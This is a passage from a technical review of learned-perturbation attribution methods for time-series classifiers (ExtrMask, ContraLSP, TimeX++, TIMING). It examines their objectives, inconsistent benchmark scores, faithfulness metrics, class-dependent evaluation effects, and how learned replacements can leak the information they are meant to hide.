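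Bant and colleagues plotted the learned replacements from the preservation game and found that most resembled a constant zero, so they question how important it is to learn them. The plots are consistent with both the ablation and the objective, since λ2·|NN(x)| is smallest when the network outputs only zeros. On standardised data, zero is each feature's average, so such a network uses extra computation to insert a value that was already known. Inserting that average also removes a recurring spike as thoroughly as the local average that Enguehard criticised.

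Bant and colleagues then revised the loss of the deletion game, which recovered meaningful replacements and in some cases outperformed the preservation game. The original deletion game therefore failed because of its particular loss, and learned replacements can be of some use when the objective rewards them for differing from zero.

*Reproducibility Study of "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"* (Fan, Cadigan et al., 2024) also reports discrepancies but generally supports two of the original conclusions: that ExtrMask outperforms other methods on artificial and real data, and that its preservation loss works better than its deletion loss. The second conclusion concerns the original loss, so it is compatible with the success of the revised one. Fan and colleagues also checked whether ExtrMask creates inputs unlike the training data, and found that it did not on the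 artificial dataset they tested. This is a mild test because the data are artificial. In the two-state series, for example, zero is an ordinary value for every feature, but it may not be for blood pressure or lactate level.

When a learned replacement turns out to be zero, the average may be a good enough replacement, in which case the effort should go into the mask. Or the penalty on NN(x) may be too crude, and a better objective would produce useful replacements. Most later methods are based on the second explanation.

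### ContraLSP

In *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticise ExtrMask because its replacements are close to zero, where data may be rare. They also warn that a replacement close to the original can leak the label. Their method, ContraLSP, changes both the replacement and the mask.

The new replacements rely on contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples with one another. A recurrent network first produces a replacement series for every example in a batch. A clustering algorithm sorts these replacements into two groups. For each one, ContraLSP takes some of its nearest neighbours in the same group and some random members of the other group, and computes the average distance to each set, D_same and D_other. The loss is

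max(0, D_other − D_same − b) + |NN(x)|

with the margin b set to 1. The aim is to move each replacement away from its own group and towards the other, so that a patient whose series resembles one group receives filler that resembles the other. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call the results counterfactuals, although the method uses no class labels, and they concede that the counterfactuals may be weak for that reason.

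The ContraLSP paper also describes the replacements as staying within the range of real data, but the loss does little to ensure this. Both groups consist of other replacements, so the loss never measures the distance to a real series, and its second term still pulls everything towards zero. The margin also seems to have the wrong sign. If D_other is 3 and D_same is 2, the replacement is still closer to its own group, yet the printed loss is max(0, 3 − 2 − 1) = 0 and exerts no further pull towards the other group. Adding the margin instead of subtracting it would enforce the stated aim. The code may differ from the formula, so anyone who reimplements ContraLSP should check it.

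On the mask side, ContraLSP uses sparse gates. Each cell has a parameter μ′, to which the method adds random noise during training before cutting the result off at 0 and 1. The penalty is the probability that the gate is open at all:

P(open) = ½ + ½·erf(μ′/(√2·δ))

where δ is the standard deviation of the noise and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that comes from the normal distribution. With δ = 0.5, a gate at 0.3 costs 0.73 and a gate at 1 costs 0.98. Opening it fully therefore costs only 0.25 more, whereas ExtrMask's price would rise by 0.7 (for λ1 = 1). Cells that matter tend to go all the way to 1, and the masks come out nearly binary. A second, small network reads each feature's series and adjusts the steepness of its gates, so that the mask follows trends over time.

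Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the two-state series, on MIMIC-III and on a "switch-feature" series. The switch-feature series has three states, each of which usually persists, and a different feature determines the label in each. They also removed parts of ContraLSP to see what each contributes.

| Method | Two-state AUP | Two-state AUR | Switch-feature AUP | Switch-feature AUR | MIMIC-III accuracy, top 20% zeroed |
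|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.971 |
| Dynamask | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.976 |
| ExtrMask | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.943 |
| ContraLSP | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.928 |
| ContraLSP, no contrastive loss | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.79 | – |
| ContraLSP, no trend network | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 | – |

They conclude that contrastive replacements are superior to other kinds, but the last two rows suggest that most of the gain comes from the mask, as with ExtrMask. Removing the contrastive loss lowers precision and recall by no more than 0.02 on either series. Removing the trend network, which acts only on the mask, lowers precision by 0.13 on one series and 0.06 on the other.

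Some of the improvement in AUR also comes from the scale of the gate values, since gates that go to 1 raise AUR even if the ranking of the cells stays the same. On the switch-feature series, ContraLSP's precision is almost identical to ExtrMask's, but its AUR is 0.15 higher.

The two-state figures look less impressive beside a trivial baseline. Liu, Zhang and colleagues print the same questionable transition matrix as earlier papers. If the matrix is right, feature 3 alone affects the label in nine steps out of ten, and a mask that always selects feature 3, without using the model, has an AUP and an AUR of about 0.9. No method in the table matches that on both measures.

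ContraLSP also needs careful tuning. Its objective has a penalty α on open gates and a weight β on the contrastive loss, which includes the penalty on the size of the replacement. On the switch-feature series with α = 1, lowering β from 2 to 0.1 reduces AUP from 0.98 to 0.18 and AUR from 0.80 to 0.01. Liu, Zhang and colleagues chose their values by comparing the scores with the known answers. An auditor with a real model has no known answers, and the method includes no check that would reveal a bad choice.

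On MIMIC-III, where the truly important features are unknown, ContraLSP lowers accuracy to 0.928, with a standard deviation of 0.020, compared with 0.943 for ExtrMask. When the scorer uses time averages, the figures are 0.980 and 0.982. Even the first difference is smaller than the one Enguehard obtained by changing a penalty weight. In his appendix, ExtrMask with λ1 = 0.01 and λ2 of at least 1 reached accuracies between 0.857 and 0.881. Comparing the two methods at single settings therefore gives little evidence about which kind of replacement is better.

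### TimeX++

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) go further in *TIMEX++*. They argue that a series made of kept readings and filler may differ so much from the training data that the model's prediction for it is unreliable. An earlier method, TimeX, addressed this by training a copy of the model on masked series, but this requires access to the model's internals, and the copy may not make its predictions in the same way as the original. TimeX++ instead keeps the original model and changes the series.

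The method's first component, the extractor, is a transformer network that reads a series and returns a probability π of keeping each cell. The same network is used for all series, so explaining a new one doesn't require a new search. The method turns the probabilities into a mask of zeros and ones, and gradients pass through this step unchanged. It then creates a reference series by filling each removed cell with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the data at that position.

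The model never receives the reference series. A second network, the conditioner, takes the mask and the full original series and produces a new series, which goes to the model. Three terms shape this output:

- a label-consistency term, which penalises any difference between the model's predictions for the original and the new series;
- a distribution term, which penalises differences between the distribution of the new series and that of the real data;
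- a distance term, the average squared difference between the new series and the reference.

The first two terms are meant to keep the new series in-distribution and the model's prediction unchanged. However, the new series no longer follows the formula m·x + (1 − m)·r. The conditioner can change readings that the mask keeps, and its input includes the readings that the mask removes. Only the distance term ties the new series to the mask.

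The penalty on the mask has an odd property too. For each cell it is

π·log(π/ρ) + (1 − π)·log((1 − π)/(1 − ρ))

where ρ is a target probability that Liu, Wang and colleagues set to 0.5. They derive it from a wish for small and nearly binary masks. At ρ = 0.5, however, the penalty is zero when π is 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at both 0 and 1. Keeping everything costs exactly as much as keeping nothing, and indecision is free. The pressure to single out important cells has to come from the other terms, and a score of 0.5 may simply mean that a cell made no difference.

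TimeX++ had the best score in 9 of 12 comparisons on four artificial datasets. On one dataset with several recurring shapes, its AUPRC was 0.847, compared with 0.712 for TimeX. The experiments also included Dynamask and WinIT, but not ExtrMask or ContraLSP, so they don't show whether TimeX++ improves on those two.

The evidence that the new series resemble real ones is good but not consistent across measures. On the same dataset, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real data was 0.06 for TimeX++ and 0.32 for the next best option, which fills the gaps with averages. But by maximum mean discrepancy, plain noise (0.009) was closer to the real data than TimeX++ (0.078).

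Liu, Wang and colleagues examined what drives the results by removing one term at a time in an experiment with electrocardiograms. The task is to detect arrhythmias, and an attribution counts as correct when it selects the QRS interval, the sharp deflection in each heartbeat.

| Version | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| TimeX++ in full | 0.660 |
| without the distribution term | 0.642 |
| without the label-consistency term | 0.621 |
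| without the distance term | 0.152 |
| TimeX, the best rival | 0.472 |

The method's main advantage is supposed to be that it makes the series in-distribution, yet the distribution term adds only 0.018. Removing the distance term makes the result much worse, which suggests that a learned perturbation needs to be tied closely to the original readings. The argument for keeping a mask makes the same point.

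The label-consistency row is the most troubling for an auditor. In the printed objective, the model under study appears only in that term. Without it, the extractor learns its mask without using the model, and it still scores 0.621, well above every competing method. Sharp deflections stand out in a heartbeat recording, and a network may learn to select them whatever the classifier does. Unless the code uses the model in some other way, a high score on this test can't establish that an attribution is faithful.

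Where the correct answer is unknown, Liu, Wang and colleagues removed the top 10 percent of cells and measured how well the model could still tell the classes apart. On brain recordings from an epilepsy dataset, removing the cells chosen by TimeX++ lowered the area under the ROC curve to 0.355, and removing those chosen by Dynamask lowered it to 0.361, when zeros replaced the removed cells. When averages replaced them, the figures were 0.845 and 0.816. The replacement used for scoring therefore affected the results far more than the choice of method did, and changing it reversed the order of the two methods.

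### The 2026 extension

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) extends TimeX++ to counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to predict a different class. Its attribution scores are those of the 2024 TimeX++ paper, rounded to three decimals, so it adds no new evidence about the attributions.

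An unrestricted search for a counterfactual often finds a faint pattern of noise that flips the prediction for no intelligible reason. The extension confines the search to the cells that a mask selects. A network produces a grid of changes, E, and the counterfactual is

x + m·E

Cells with a mask value of 0 keep their original readings. During training, the method adds some variation from real examples of the target class and penalises any resulting change outside the mask.

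On the electrocardiograms, 85 percent of the extension's counterfactuals reached the target class, and the mask allowed changes to about 8 percent of the cells. CoMTE, a competing method that copies segments from records of another class, reached the target class every time but changed the entire record. However, the extension's counterfactuals were about twice as far from the original record as CoMTE's, measured by squared differences (0.77 against 0.38), so changing only a few readings may still produce a record that no patient would have.

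Zheng and colleagues present the counterfactual as a causal check on the attribution, since the model must depend on the selected cells if changing them flips its prediction. Such a flip is useful evidence that the model used those inputs, and an auditor can reproduce it by running the model once. But it supports the attribution only if both use the same mask. The printed procedure trains in one mode at a time, with the target probability ρ at 0.5 for attributions and 0.1 for counterfactuals, so the cells that flip the prediction may not be the ones the attribution ranked highest. A flip also gives no evidence about the cells outside the mask, because the search never changes them.

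## Do faithfulness scores measure faithfulness?

Scores based on artificial data assume that the model relies on the same inputs that generated the labels. Scores based on removing the top-ranked inputs depend on how the model reacts to whatever replaces them. Either kind of score can therefore be poor even when the attribution is correct.

### One dataset, four sets of scores

If a score measured a stable property of an attribution method, different teams would get similar results on the same data. At least four teams have used the two-state series, so we can check this. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) reports the latest of the four sets of results. Each cell below gives the area under the precision curve (AUP), followed by the area under the recall curve (AUR). LIME, an older method, fits a linear model to the outputs around one input and uses that model's weights as scores.

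| Method | Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021 | Enguehard, 2023 | Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Jang and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.45 | – | – |
| Occlusion | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.87 / 0.39 | 0.90 / 0.30 | 0.88 / 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.49 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.44 | – | 0.94 / 0.33 |
| FIT | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.55 | – | 0.48 / 0.61 |
| Dynamask | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.36 / 0.79 | 0.34 / 0.51 |
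| ExtrMask | – | 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.01 |

Dynamask had by far the highest precision in 2021 but the lowest in the table in 2025, about the precision expected from selecting cells at random. LIME's precision nearly doubled between the first two papers. ExtrMask's recall was almost the same in two papers and close to zero in the next.

Enguehard attributes the differences from the 2021 results to faults in the original code. His footnote cites three entries in the code's public issue tracker but doesn't describe the faults. These faults can't explain the changes after 2023. The later scores for occlusion and LIME are fairly stable, while those for Dynamask and ExtrMask keep changing. One likely reason is that the mask methods depend on more settings. In Enguehard's own tests, lowering λ2, the weight on the size of the replacement, from 1 to 0.1 reduced ExtrMask's recall from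 0.75 to 0.08. A new team that makes a small change to the loss could easily get a very different mask.

Between the 2021 experiment and the rerun, the precision of integrated gradients rose from 0.56 to 0.92 and its recall fell from 0.78 to 0.45, which suggests a difference in scale. The recall score, AUR, is the average mask value over the cells that matter, so those cells must have received much lower values in the rerun. In the 2021 experiment, a threshold of 0.5 selected 87 percent of all cells for integrated gradients, compared with 32 percent for Dynamask. Selecting so many cells lowers precision and raises recall.

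Crabbé and van der Schaar also reported two measures that depend only on how a method ranks the cells. Integrated gradients scored 0.91 and Dynamask 0.93 on the area under the ROC curve, and they scored 0.79 and 0.85 on the area under the precision-recall curve. The two methods ranked the cells almost equally well, but their AUPs were 0.56 and 0.88, so a reader who looked only at AUP would conclude that integrated gradients had failed.

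The other two measures in these papers have a more basic flaw. One is the mask entropy, which is low when mask values are close to 0 or 1. The other is the mask information,

I = −Σ ln(1 − m)

Both sums run over only the cells that truly matter. A mask that sets every cell in the grid to 1 therefore has perfect recall, zero entropy and infinite information, even though it identifies nothing. Only its precision is poor. Enguehard reports that ExtrMask beats every other method on recall, information and entropy, the three measures that can be improved by keeping too many cells, but not on precision. ExtrMask's precision of 0.89 shows that it did not simply keep everything, but the three wins are weaker evidence than they appear.

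### The model may need the "irrelevant" inputs

Even a reliable comparison with the planted answer would measure faithfulness only if the planted answer described the model. In the two-state series, feature 2 determines the probability of the label in the first state and feature 3 determines it in the second, so the benchmark counts only that feature's cell as important at each step. But the network has to infer the state from the readings, which makes readings that the benchmark treats as irrelevant useful. A reading that determines which other reading counts is sometimes called a control-flow feature.

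We can use the state averages in the appendix of Crabbé and van der Schaar to calculate how useful these readings are. The result is an inference from those published numbers, not an experimental finding.

The printed transition matrix makes each state independent of the ones before it, so only the current readings carry information about the state. Let σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and let q be the probability that the series is in the first state, given the current readings. If we ignore covariances of 0.01, Bayes' rule gives

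q = σ(0.25·x₁ + 2.5·x₂ + 2.5·x₃ − 2.45)

Each weight is the difference between a feature's two averages divided by the variance, 0.8. For features 2 and 3, the difference is 2.0, so they are equally informative about the state. The constant mostly reflects the fact that the second state is nine times as common as the first. The best possible prediction of the label is then

P(label = 1) = q·σ(x₂) + (1 − q)·σ(x₃)

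Suppose the series is in the first state and all three readings are at their averages for that state. The table shows what happens when one reading changes to its average for the other state.

| Readings | Probability of first state | Predicted probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1.6, 0.5 | 94% | 82% |
| Feature 1 changed to −0.1 | 94% | 82% |
| Feature 2 changed to −0.4 | 10% | 60% |
| Feature 3 changed to −1.5 | 10% | 25% |

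The benchmark counts feature 2 as important at this step and feature 3 as irrelevant, but changing feature 3 has the larger effect on the prediction. An attribution that ranked feature 3 first would be faithful to this predictor, but the benchmark would count that top ranking as an error.

The planted answer works better in the second state. With all readings at their averages in that state, the predicted probability is 18 percent. Changing feature 3 raises it to 60 percent, while changing feature 2 raises it only to 25 percent. If the printed matrix is correct, nine in ten steps are in the second state, so the problem does limited damage to the average score. If the two states were equally common, the problem would affect half of the steps. Changing either feature in the first state would then lower the prediction from 83 to 51 percent, so neither would deserve the higher score.

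A trained network may not match the best possible predictor. It may rely too heavily on feature 3, for example, or fail to learn that feature 1 is weakly informative. The planted answer stays the same whatever the network learned, which is another reason to doubt the score. Jang and colleagues make the same general objection to artificial benchmarks, that nothing guarantees a model focuses on the inputs that generated its labels.

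The switch-feature series has the same structure, but its states persist with a probability of 0.95 per step, so a good model can also infer the current state from earlier readings. The benchmark still counts only the one reading per step that enters the formula for that step's label.

Planted benchmarks for time series have a longer history. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, by Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), as evidence that methods which treat every time step as a separate feature perform poorly on recurrent networks. They also cite it as evidence that attribution is difficult when few features are relevant and when few time steps are relevant, and the two versions of their white-box experiment test these cases.

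In a test with a trained network, a low score can mean that the attribution is wrong or that the network did not use the planted inputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar acknowledge that an attribution method's measured performance depends on the model it explains. Their white-box experiment avoids this ambiguity by replacing the network with a known formula. The formula is less realistic than a trained network because it has no hidden state to infer and no training data from which to learn something unexpected.

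### Removing a fifth of a patient's record

In Enguehard's main comparison on MIMIC-III, the scorer replaces the top-ranked 20 percent of each patient's record. The table gives the share of predictions that stay the same (lower is better) and comprehensiveness (higher is better).

| Method | Unchanged, time averages | Comprehensiveness, time averages | Unchanged, zeros | Comprehensiveness, zeros |
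|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | 0.0002 | 97.2% | 0.0001 |
| Occlusion | 98.8% | −0.0019 | 97.1% | −0.0040 |
| LIME | 99.6% | −0.0007 | 98.3% | −0.0052 |
| Dynamask | 99.0% | 0.0002 | 97.5% | −0.0013 |
| ExtrMask | 98.1% | 0.0153 | 94.3% | 0.1090 |

When time averages replace the readings that a method ranks as most important, between 98.1 and 99.6 percent of predictions stay the same across the nine methods. In a test set of about 4,600 patients, a fifth of the data, between 18 and 87 predictions would change. Comprehensiveness is negative for five of the eight rival methods, which means that the model's confidence rose slightly on average without those readings.

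These results could mean that almost every attribution is poor, or that the test is too weak to distinguish good attributions from bad ones. There are good reasons to suspect the test. Enguehard observes that many of the measurements vary little over time, so a patient's own average is often close to the reading it replaces. An attribution that correctly ranked age highest would also use 48 of its roughly 298 removals on cells the scorer can't change.

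The share of unchanged predictions also depends on how many deaths the model predicts. Suppose the model predicts death for 6 percent of patients, and replacement can only change those predictions to survival. Then 94 percent of predictions stay the same even if the attribution is perfect. Similarly, when Enguehard masks the last 12 hours, every predicted death flips to survival, but a score averaged over all patients would make this effect look small.

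The comparison also lacks a random baseline. We can't tell whether 98.8 percent is better than chance without knowing how many predictions flip when the scorer removes 298 cells at random.

ExtrMask has the best result in every column, and its advantage is much larger with zeros. Its training also pushes the learned replacements towards zero, so the mask learns which readings the model needs when the others are close to zero. The scorer then tests the attribution by setting readings to zero, which puts methods that used a different replacement during their search at a disadvantage.

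This match can't explain the whole advantage. Dynamask had a similar match with the other test, since it replaced readings with each patient's average over time, and it still did worse than ExtrMask there. But Dynamask's match may not have helped it much, because the search gets almost no information about which readings matter if the replacement barely changes the record.

A fairer comparison would score every method with several replacements, including some that no method used in its search, and report how each method's rank changes. Enguehard's two tables do part of this, and ExtrMask ranks first in both. But they don't show how much of its lead when zeros are the replacement comes from the shared replacement.

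### When effects cancel out

Jang and colleagues identify a different problem with removing many inputs at once. Some readings raise the predicted probability and others lower it. If an attribution correctly ranks both kinds at the top, removing them together can leave the prediction almost unchanged.

Suppose a model predicts a 50 percent risk of death. A high lactate value adds 30 percentage points, a good blood pressure subtracts 30, and two minor readings add 5 each. The best attribution of size two selects lactate and blood pressure. Removing both leaves the risk at 50 percent, so this attribution scores zero on the test. Removing the two minor readings lowers the risk to 40 percent, so a poor attribution that selects them scores higher.

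Jang and colleagues showed this in practice by scoring integrated gradients twice on MIMIC-III. The method gives each reading a signed score, which indicates whether the reading raises or lowers the prediction. When they ranked readings by absolute score and removed the top 10 percent, 97.4 percent of predictions stayed the same. When they kept the signs, so that the removed readings all pushed in the same direction, the figure fell to 85.5 percent. ExtrMask, the best of the three recent mask methods in the comparison, reached 93.0 percent. Changing the sorting rule was therefore enough to turn an ordinary result into the best one, even though the attributions were identical.

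Their alternative is to remove the inputs one at a time and add up the changes. Let x_k be the series after removal of the k inputs with the highest absolute scores. The cumulative prediction difference is

CPD = Σ ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁, for k from 0 to K − 1

where F returns the probabilities of all classes and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes. CPD measures the total distance that the prediction travels, while the usual test measures only the distance between its start and end points. In the example, removing lactate and then blood pressure moves the risk by 30 points twice, a total of 60, compared with 10 for the minor readings. The formula doubles both totals, because the probability of survival changes by the same amount as the probability of death.

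A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), removes the lowest-ranked inputs first. A low CPP means that removing the inputs ranked as unimportant has little effect. This is closer to what an auditor needs to claim that a model did not use an input, although it still tests only one order of removal and one replacement.

CPD changes the ranking of methods considerably. The table gives results for MIMIC-III with zeros as the replacement.

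| Method | Unchanged after removing top 20% | CPD over top 50 cells |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.013 |
| ExtrMask | 93.2% | 0.204 |
| Dynamask | 97.4% | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| Occlusion | 99.1% | 0.016 |

ContraLSP ranks first of 14 methods on the usual test and last on CPD. Integrated gradients, a general method that predates all the time-series methods in the table, ranks second on CPD. It also has a higher CPD than ExtrMask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ on all five other real datasets, which cover physical activity, boiler faults, brain recordings, wafer manufacturing and household appliances.

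Jang and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that mask methods tend to assign zero importance to readings that count against the prediction. Enguehard's results are consistent with this. When he kept only ExtrMask's top 20 percent of cells and set the rest to zero, the model's confidence in its original prediction rose by 7 percentage points on average, so the discarded cells must have included some evidence against the prediction. An auditor who treated those cells as unused would miss readings that made the model less certain.

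TIMING, the method that gives the paper its name, scores best on CPD. It modifies integrated gradients by holding random stretches of the series at their true values while the other readings rise from zero, which keeps the intermediate series closer to real ones. It takes about 0.04 seconds per patient. However, it loses a useful guarantee of integrated gradients, that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real and the zeroed series.

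### Limits of the cumulative measures

TIMING's CPD advantage over integrated gradients on MIMIC-III is only 0.024, and each score has a standard error of 0.021. When averages replace the removed readings, the two methods score 0.177 and 0.172. The gap between these two methods and the mask methods is much larger, and is more convincing evidence that the choice of measure matters.

The shared replacement is also an issue here, because integrated gradients and TIMING both measure readings against zero, and the scores in the table come from setting readings to zero. Replacing readings with averages instead lowers the CPD over the top 10 percent of cells from 0.549 to 0.243 for integrated gradients and from 0.305 to 0.154 for ExtrMask. Integrated gradients still scores higher than ExtrMask, so the shared zero alone does not explain its lead.

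CPD may also underrate nearly binary masks. It needs a complete ranking of the inputs, which a mask that gives hundreds of cells a value of 1 doesn't provide. The 50 cells in the table are only 3 percent of a record with 48 hours and 32 features. If ContraLSP gives many more than 50 cells the same top score, the software picks among them arbitrarily. Its CPD could then be low because it doesn't rank the cells within a good selection. This would also fit its results on the usual test, where it does poorly after 10 percent of cells are removed (98.1 percent unchanged) and best after 20 percent. Breaking the ties at random several times and reporting the spread in CPD would show how much they matter.

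A poor attribution can also have a high CPD. If the model reacts erratically to partly erased records, its prediction may move back and forth, which raises the CPD. Jang and colleagues warn that a method could also inflate the measure by alternating between positive and negative inputs, and advise against using signs to order the inputs.

On artificial data, CPD agrees with the planted answer in one case and disagrees in the other. On the two-state series, CPD and AUP rank eight methods in the same order, except that two neighbours, FIT and ExtrMask, swap places. Both rank LIME first and Dynamask last. AUR ranks the methods very differently, with FIT first and Dynamask second, which supports the suspicion that AUR mostly reflects the scale of the scores.

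On the switch-feature series, ExtrMask and ContraLSP have the highest AUPs of 11 methods, at 0.98 and 0.97, but rank only eighth and ninth on CPD. Jang and colleagues conclude that the two methods prioritize recovering the planted inputs over explaining the model. That is possible, since the model may use other inputs to infer the state. But ties in the masks could also produce this result, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

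### Scores that depend on the predicted class

An average over all predictions can also hide differences between classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that removal tests can work well for one predicted class and poorly for another. They suspect this happens because the replacement value resembles one of the classes. For example, a classifier might have learned to associate flat sensor readings with normal operation. Replacing the important part of a faulty series with zeros would make it look normal, so the prediction would change. Doing the same to a normal series would make it look even more normal, so the prediction would stay the same. The attribution for the first series would then score well and the one for the second poorly, even if both were correct.

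Their score compares two orders of removal. The scorer removes inputs from most to least important, then starts again and removes them from least to most important. The degradation score is the average gap between the two resulting curves:

DS = average of (predicted probability, least important first − predicted probability, most important first)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means that removing the top-ranked inputs first does more damage than removing the bottom-ranked inputs first. Because both orders use the same replacement, the score corrects for damage that the replacement would do anywhere in the series, but not for a replacement that supports the predicted class.

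Baer and colleagues tested five attribution methods on four public datasets and two neural network architectures, ResNet and InceptionTime. They used six standard ways of replacing values and constants from −2 to 2. The class differences appeared across architectures, attribution methods and replacements, and they were often largest for the replacements with the best average scores. A researcher who picks the replacement that produces the clearest results may therefore pick the one with the strongest class bias. To address the problem of unfamiliar replacements, some researchers have included perturbed series in the model's training.

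To account for the class differences, they subtract a penalty from the average score. For two classes, the adjusted score is

DS_c = DS − α·½|DS₁ − DS₀|

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average is 0.5 and the adjusted score with α = 1 is 0. In fact, with two classes of equal size and α = 1, the adjusted score always equals the lower of the two class scores. Reporting both scores separately would give the reader more information.

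The four public datasets have no known correct attributions, so they can't show whether the test is biased or the attributions are worse for one class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) address this with artificial data in a second paper, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* They built series of 150 steps from random noise and inserted one pattern (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend) at a random position. The two classes differed only in the pattern's size. In four datasets, the pattern was twice as high in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long.

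They scored three attribution methods on two measures. The first was how well the top-ranked steps matched the pattern's position, corrected for the pattern's length, and the second was the degradation score. Attributions scored better for class 1 on the first measure in seven of the eight datasets, but better for class 0 on the degradation score in six of the eight. Across individual series, the average correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

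On the sine waves of different heights, for example, integrated gradients for ResNet matched the pattern's position better in class 1 (0.26) than in class 0 (0.17). But when zeros replaced the removed values, its degradation score was 0.78 for class 0 and −0.07 for class 1. By that score, the attributions were excellent for class 0 and slightly worse than a random ranking for class 1.

The reversal is an average over two architectures and doesn't hold equally for both. With zeros as the replacement, InceptionTime had a higher degradation score for class 1 in 16 of the 24 combinations of dataset and attribution method. On the rising trends of different heights, for example, integrated gradients scored −0.01 for class 0 and 0.72 for class 1. Both architectures learned from the same data, so the difference must come from the trained models and how they respond to the replacement. This fits the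 idea that the bias comes from the classifier, although the experiment doesn't test it directly.

When the two measures disagree, either could be wrong. Baer and colleagues point out that a model may legitimately rely on only part of a pattern. For example, it may need only the edges to detect a level shift, and an attribution that marked only the edges would be faithful but would match the full pattern poorly. The experiments also tested only general-purpose attribution methods on single-feature series, and none of the learned masks. Still, the measures disagreed even in a very simple setting, where the pattern was in one place and most of the networks classified more than 90 percent of series correctly.

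Class differences matter for a mortality model because the test replaces removed values with those of typical patients. A record full of average values probably looks like a survivor's, so a removal test would be sensitive for patients the model expects to die but would detect little for those it expects to live. The second group is usually much larger, so it would dominate the average. An auditor using this test should report results separately for predicted deaths and predicted survivals, and compare each with the results of removing the same number of randomly selected cells.

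## Can a learned replacement carry the information it is meant to remove?

Suppose a hospital model raises an alarm whenever a patient's lactate at hour 30 is above 0.4, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. One patient has a reading of 2. If the replacement is always 0, replacing this reading turns the alarm off, so a preservation mask has to keep it. ExtrMask's replacement comes from a neural network that receives the whole series, including the readings that the mask hides. The network can replace the reading with 2, copying it exactly, or with 0.5, which still sets off the alarm. Either way, the prediction stays the same with a mask value of 0, so the attribution marks the reading as unimportant even though the alarm depends entirely on it.

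This is replacement leakage, where the replacement carries information about the input it hides. To get this result, the network has to respond to the hidden reading, because writing 0.5 for everyone would set off alarms for patients with normal lactate. The generator in FIT can't copy the reading this way, because it bases its replacements on earlier readings and never receives the one it replaces.

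Leakage makes inputs look less important than they are, so it most weakens the claim that a model did not use an input.

### When hiding a reading costs less than keeping it

Enguehard's objective penalizes the size of the replacement with the term λ2·|NN(x)|. Whether this prevents such leaks depends on how heavily the objective penalizes the alternative. The calculation below is an inference from the printed objective, not a published result.

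Keeping a reading means setting its mask value to 1, which costs λ1. The network can then output 0 in that cell at no charge. Hiding the reading behind a value r that preserves the prediction means setting the mask to 0 and paying λ2·|r|. The prediction error is the same in both cases, so hiding is cheaper whenever

λ2·|r| < λ1, or equivalently |r| < λ1/λ2

For the lactate reading, with λ1 = 1, the costs are as follows.

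| Replacement r | λ2 | Cost of keeping | Cost of hiding | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a copy) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | hiding |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | hiding |
| 2 (a copy) | 1 | 1 | 2 | keeping |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | hiding |

Raising λ2 to 1 makes the copy too expensive, but the smaller value still leaks.

The table assumes that mask values are 0 or 1, but ExtrMask also allows fractions. A mask value of 0.25 with a replacement of 0 turns the reading of 2 into 0.5, which is enough for the alarm, and adds a penalty of 0.25. With λ2 = 1, this is a lower penalty than hiding adds, and the attribution gives the decisive reading a score of 0.25. With λ2 = 0.1, hiding still has the lower penalty. In general, reaching a value s by keeping a fraction of the reading x adds a penalty of λ1·s/|x|, while writing s into the replacement adds λ2·s. Since s cancels, hiding has the lower penalty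 with fractional masks when |x| < λ1/λ2, however small the required signal is.

On standardised data, about 68 percent of the readings of a bell-shaped feature lie between −1 and 1. With equal weights, the penalty for copying any of these readings through the network is smaller than the penalty for keeping it through the mask. Many of them are close to the average and would hardly affect the prediction anyway, but that is not true of every feature. If 10 percent of patients have a yes-or-no characteristic, standardising it gives those patients a value of 3 and everyone else a value of −0.33. Copying then has a smaller penalty than keeping for the 90 percent and a larger one for the 10 percent. An auditor checking the scores for such a characteristic, perhaps membership of an ethnic minority, could find zeros for most patients even if the model used it for all of them.

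One replacement value can also do the work of many readings. In the "rare time" version of the white-box experiment, the formula adds up the squares of 25 features at each of five steps. If the squares average about 1, the output at such a step is about 25. Keeping all 25 readings costs 25·λ1. Hiding them all and writing a 5 into one of the cells gives the same output for 5·λ2, so hiding pays unless λ2 is more than five times λ1. For n hidden readings, the condition becomes

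λ2·Σ|r| < n·λ1

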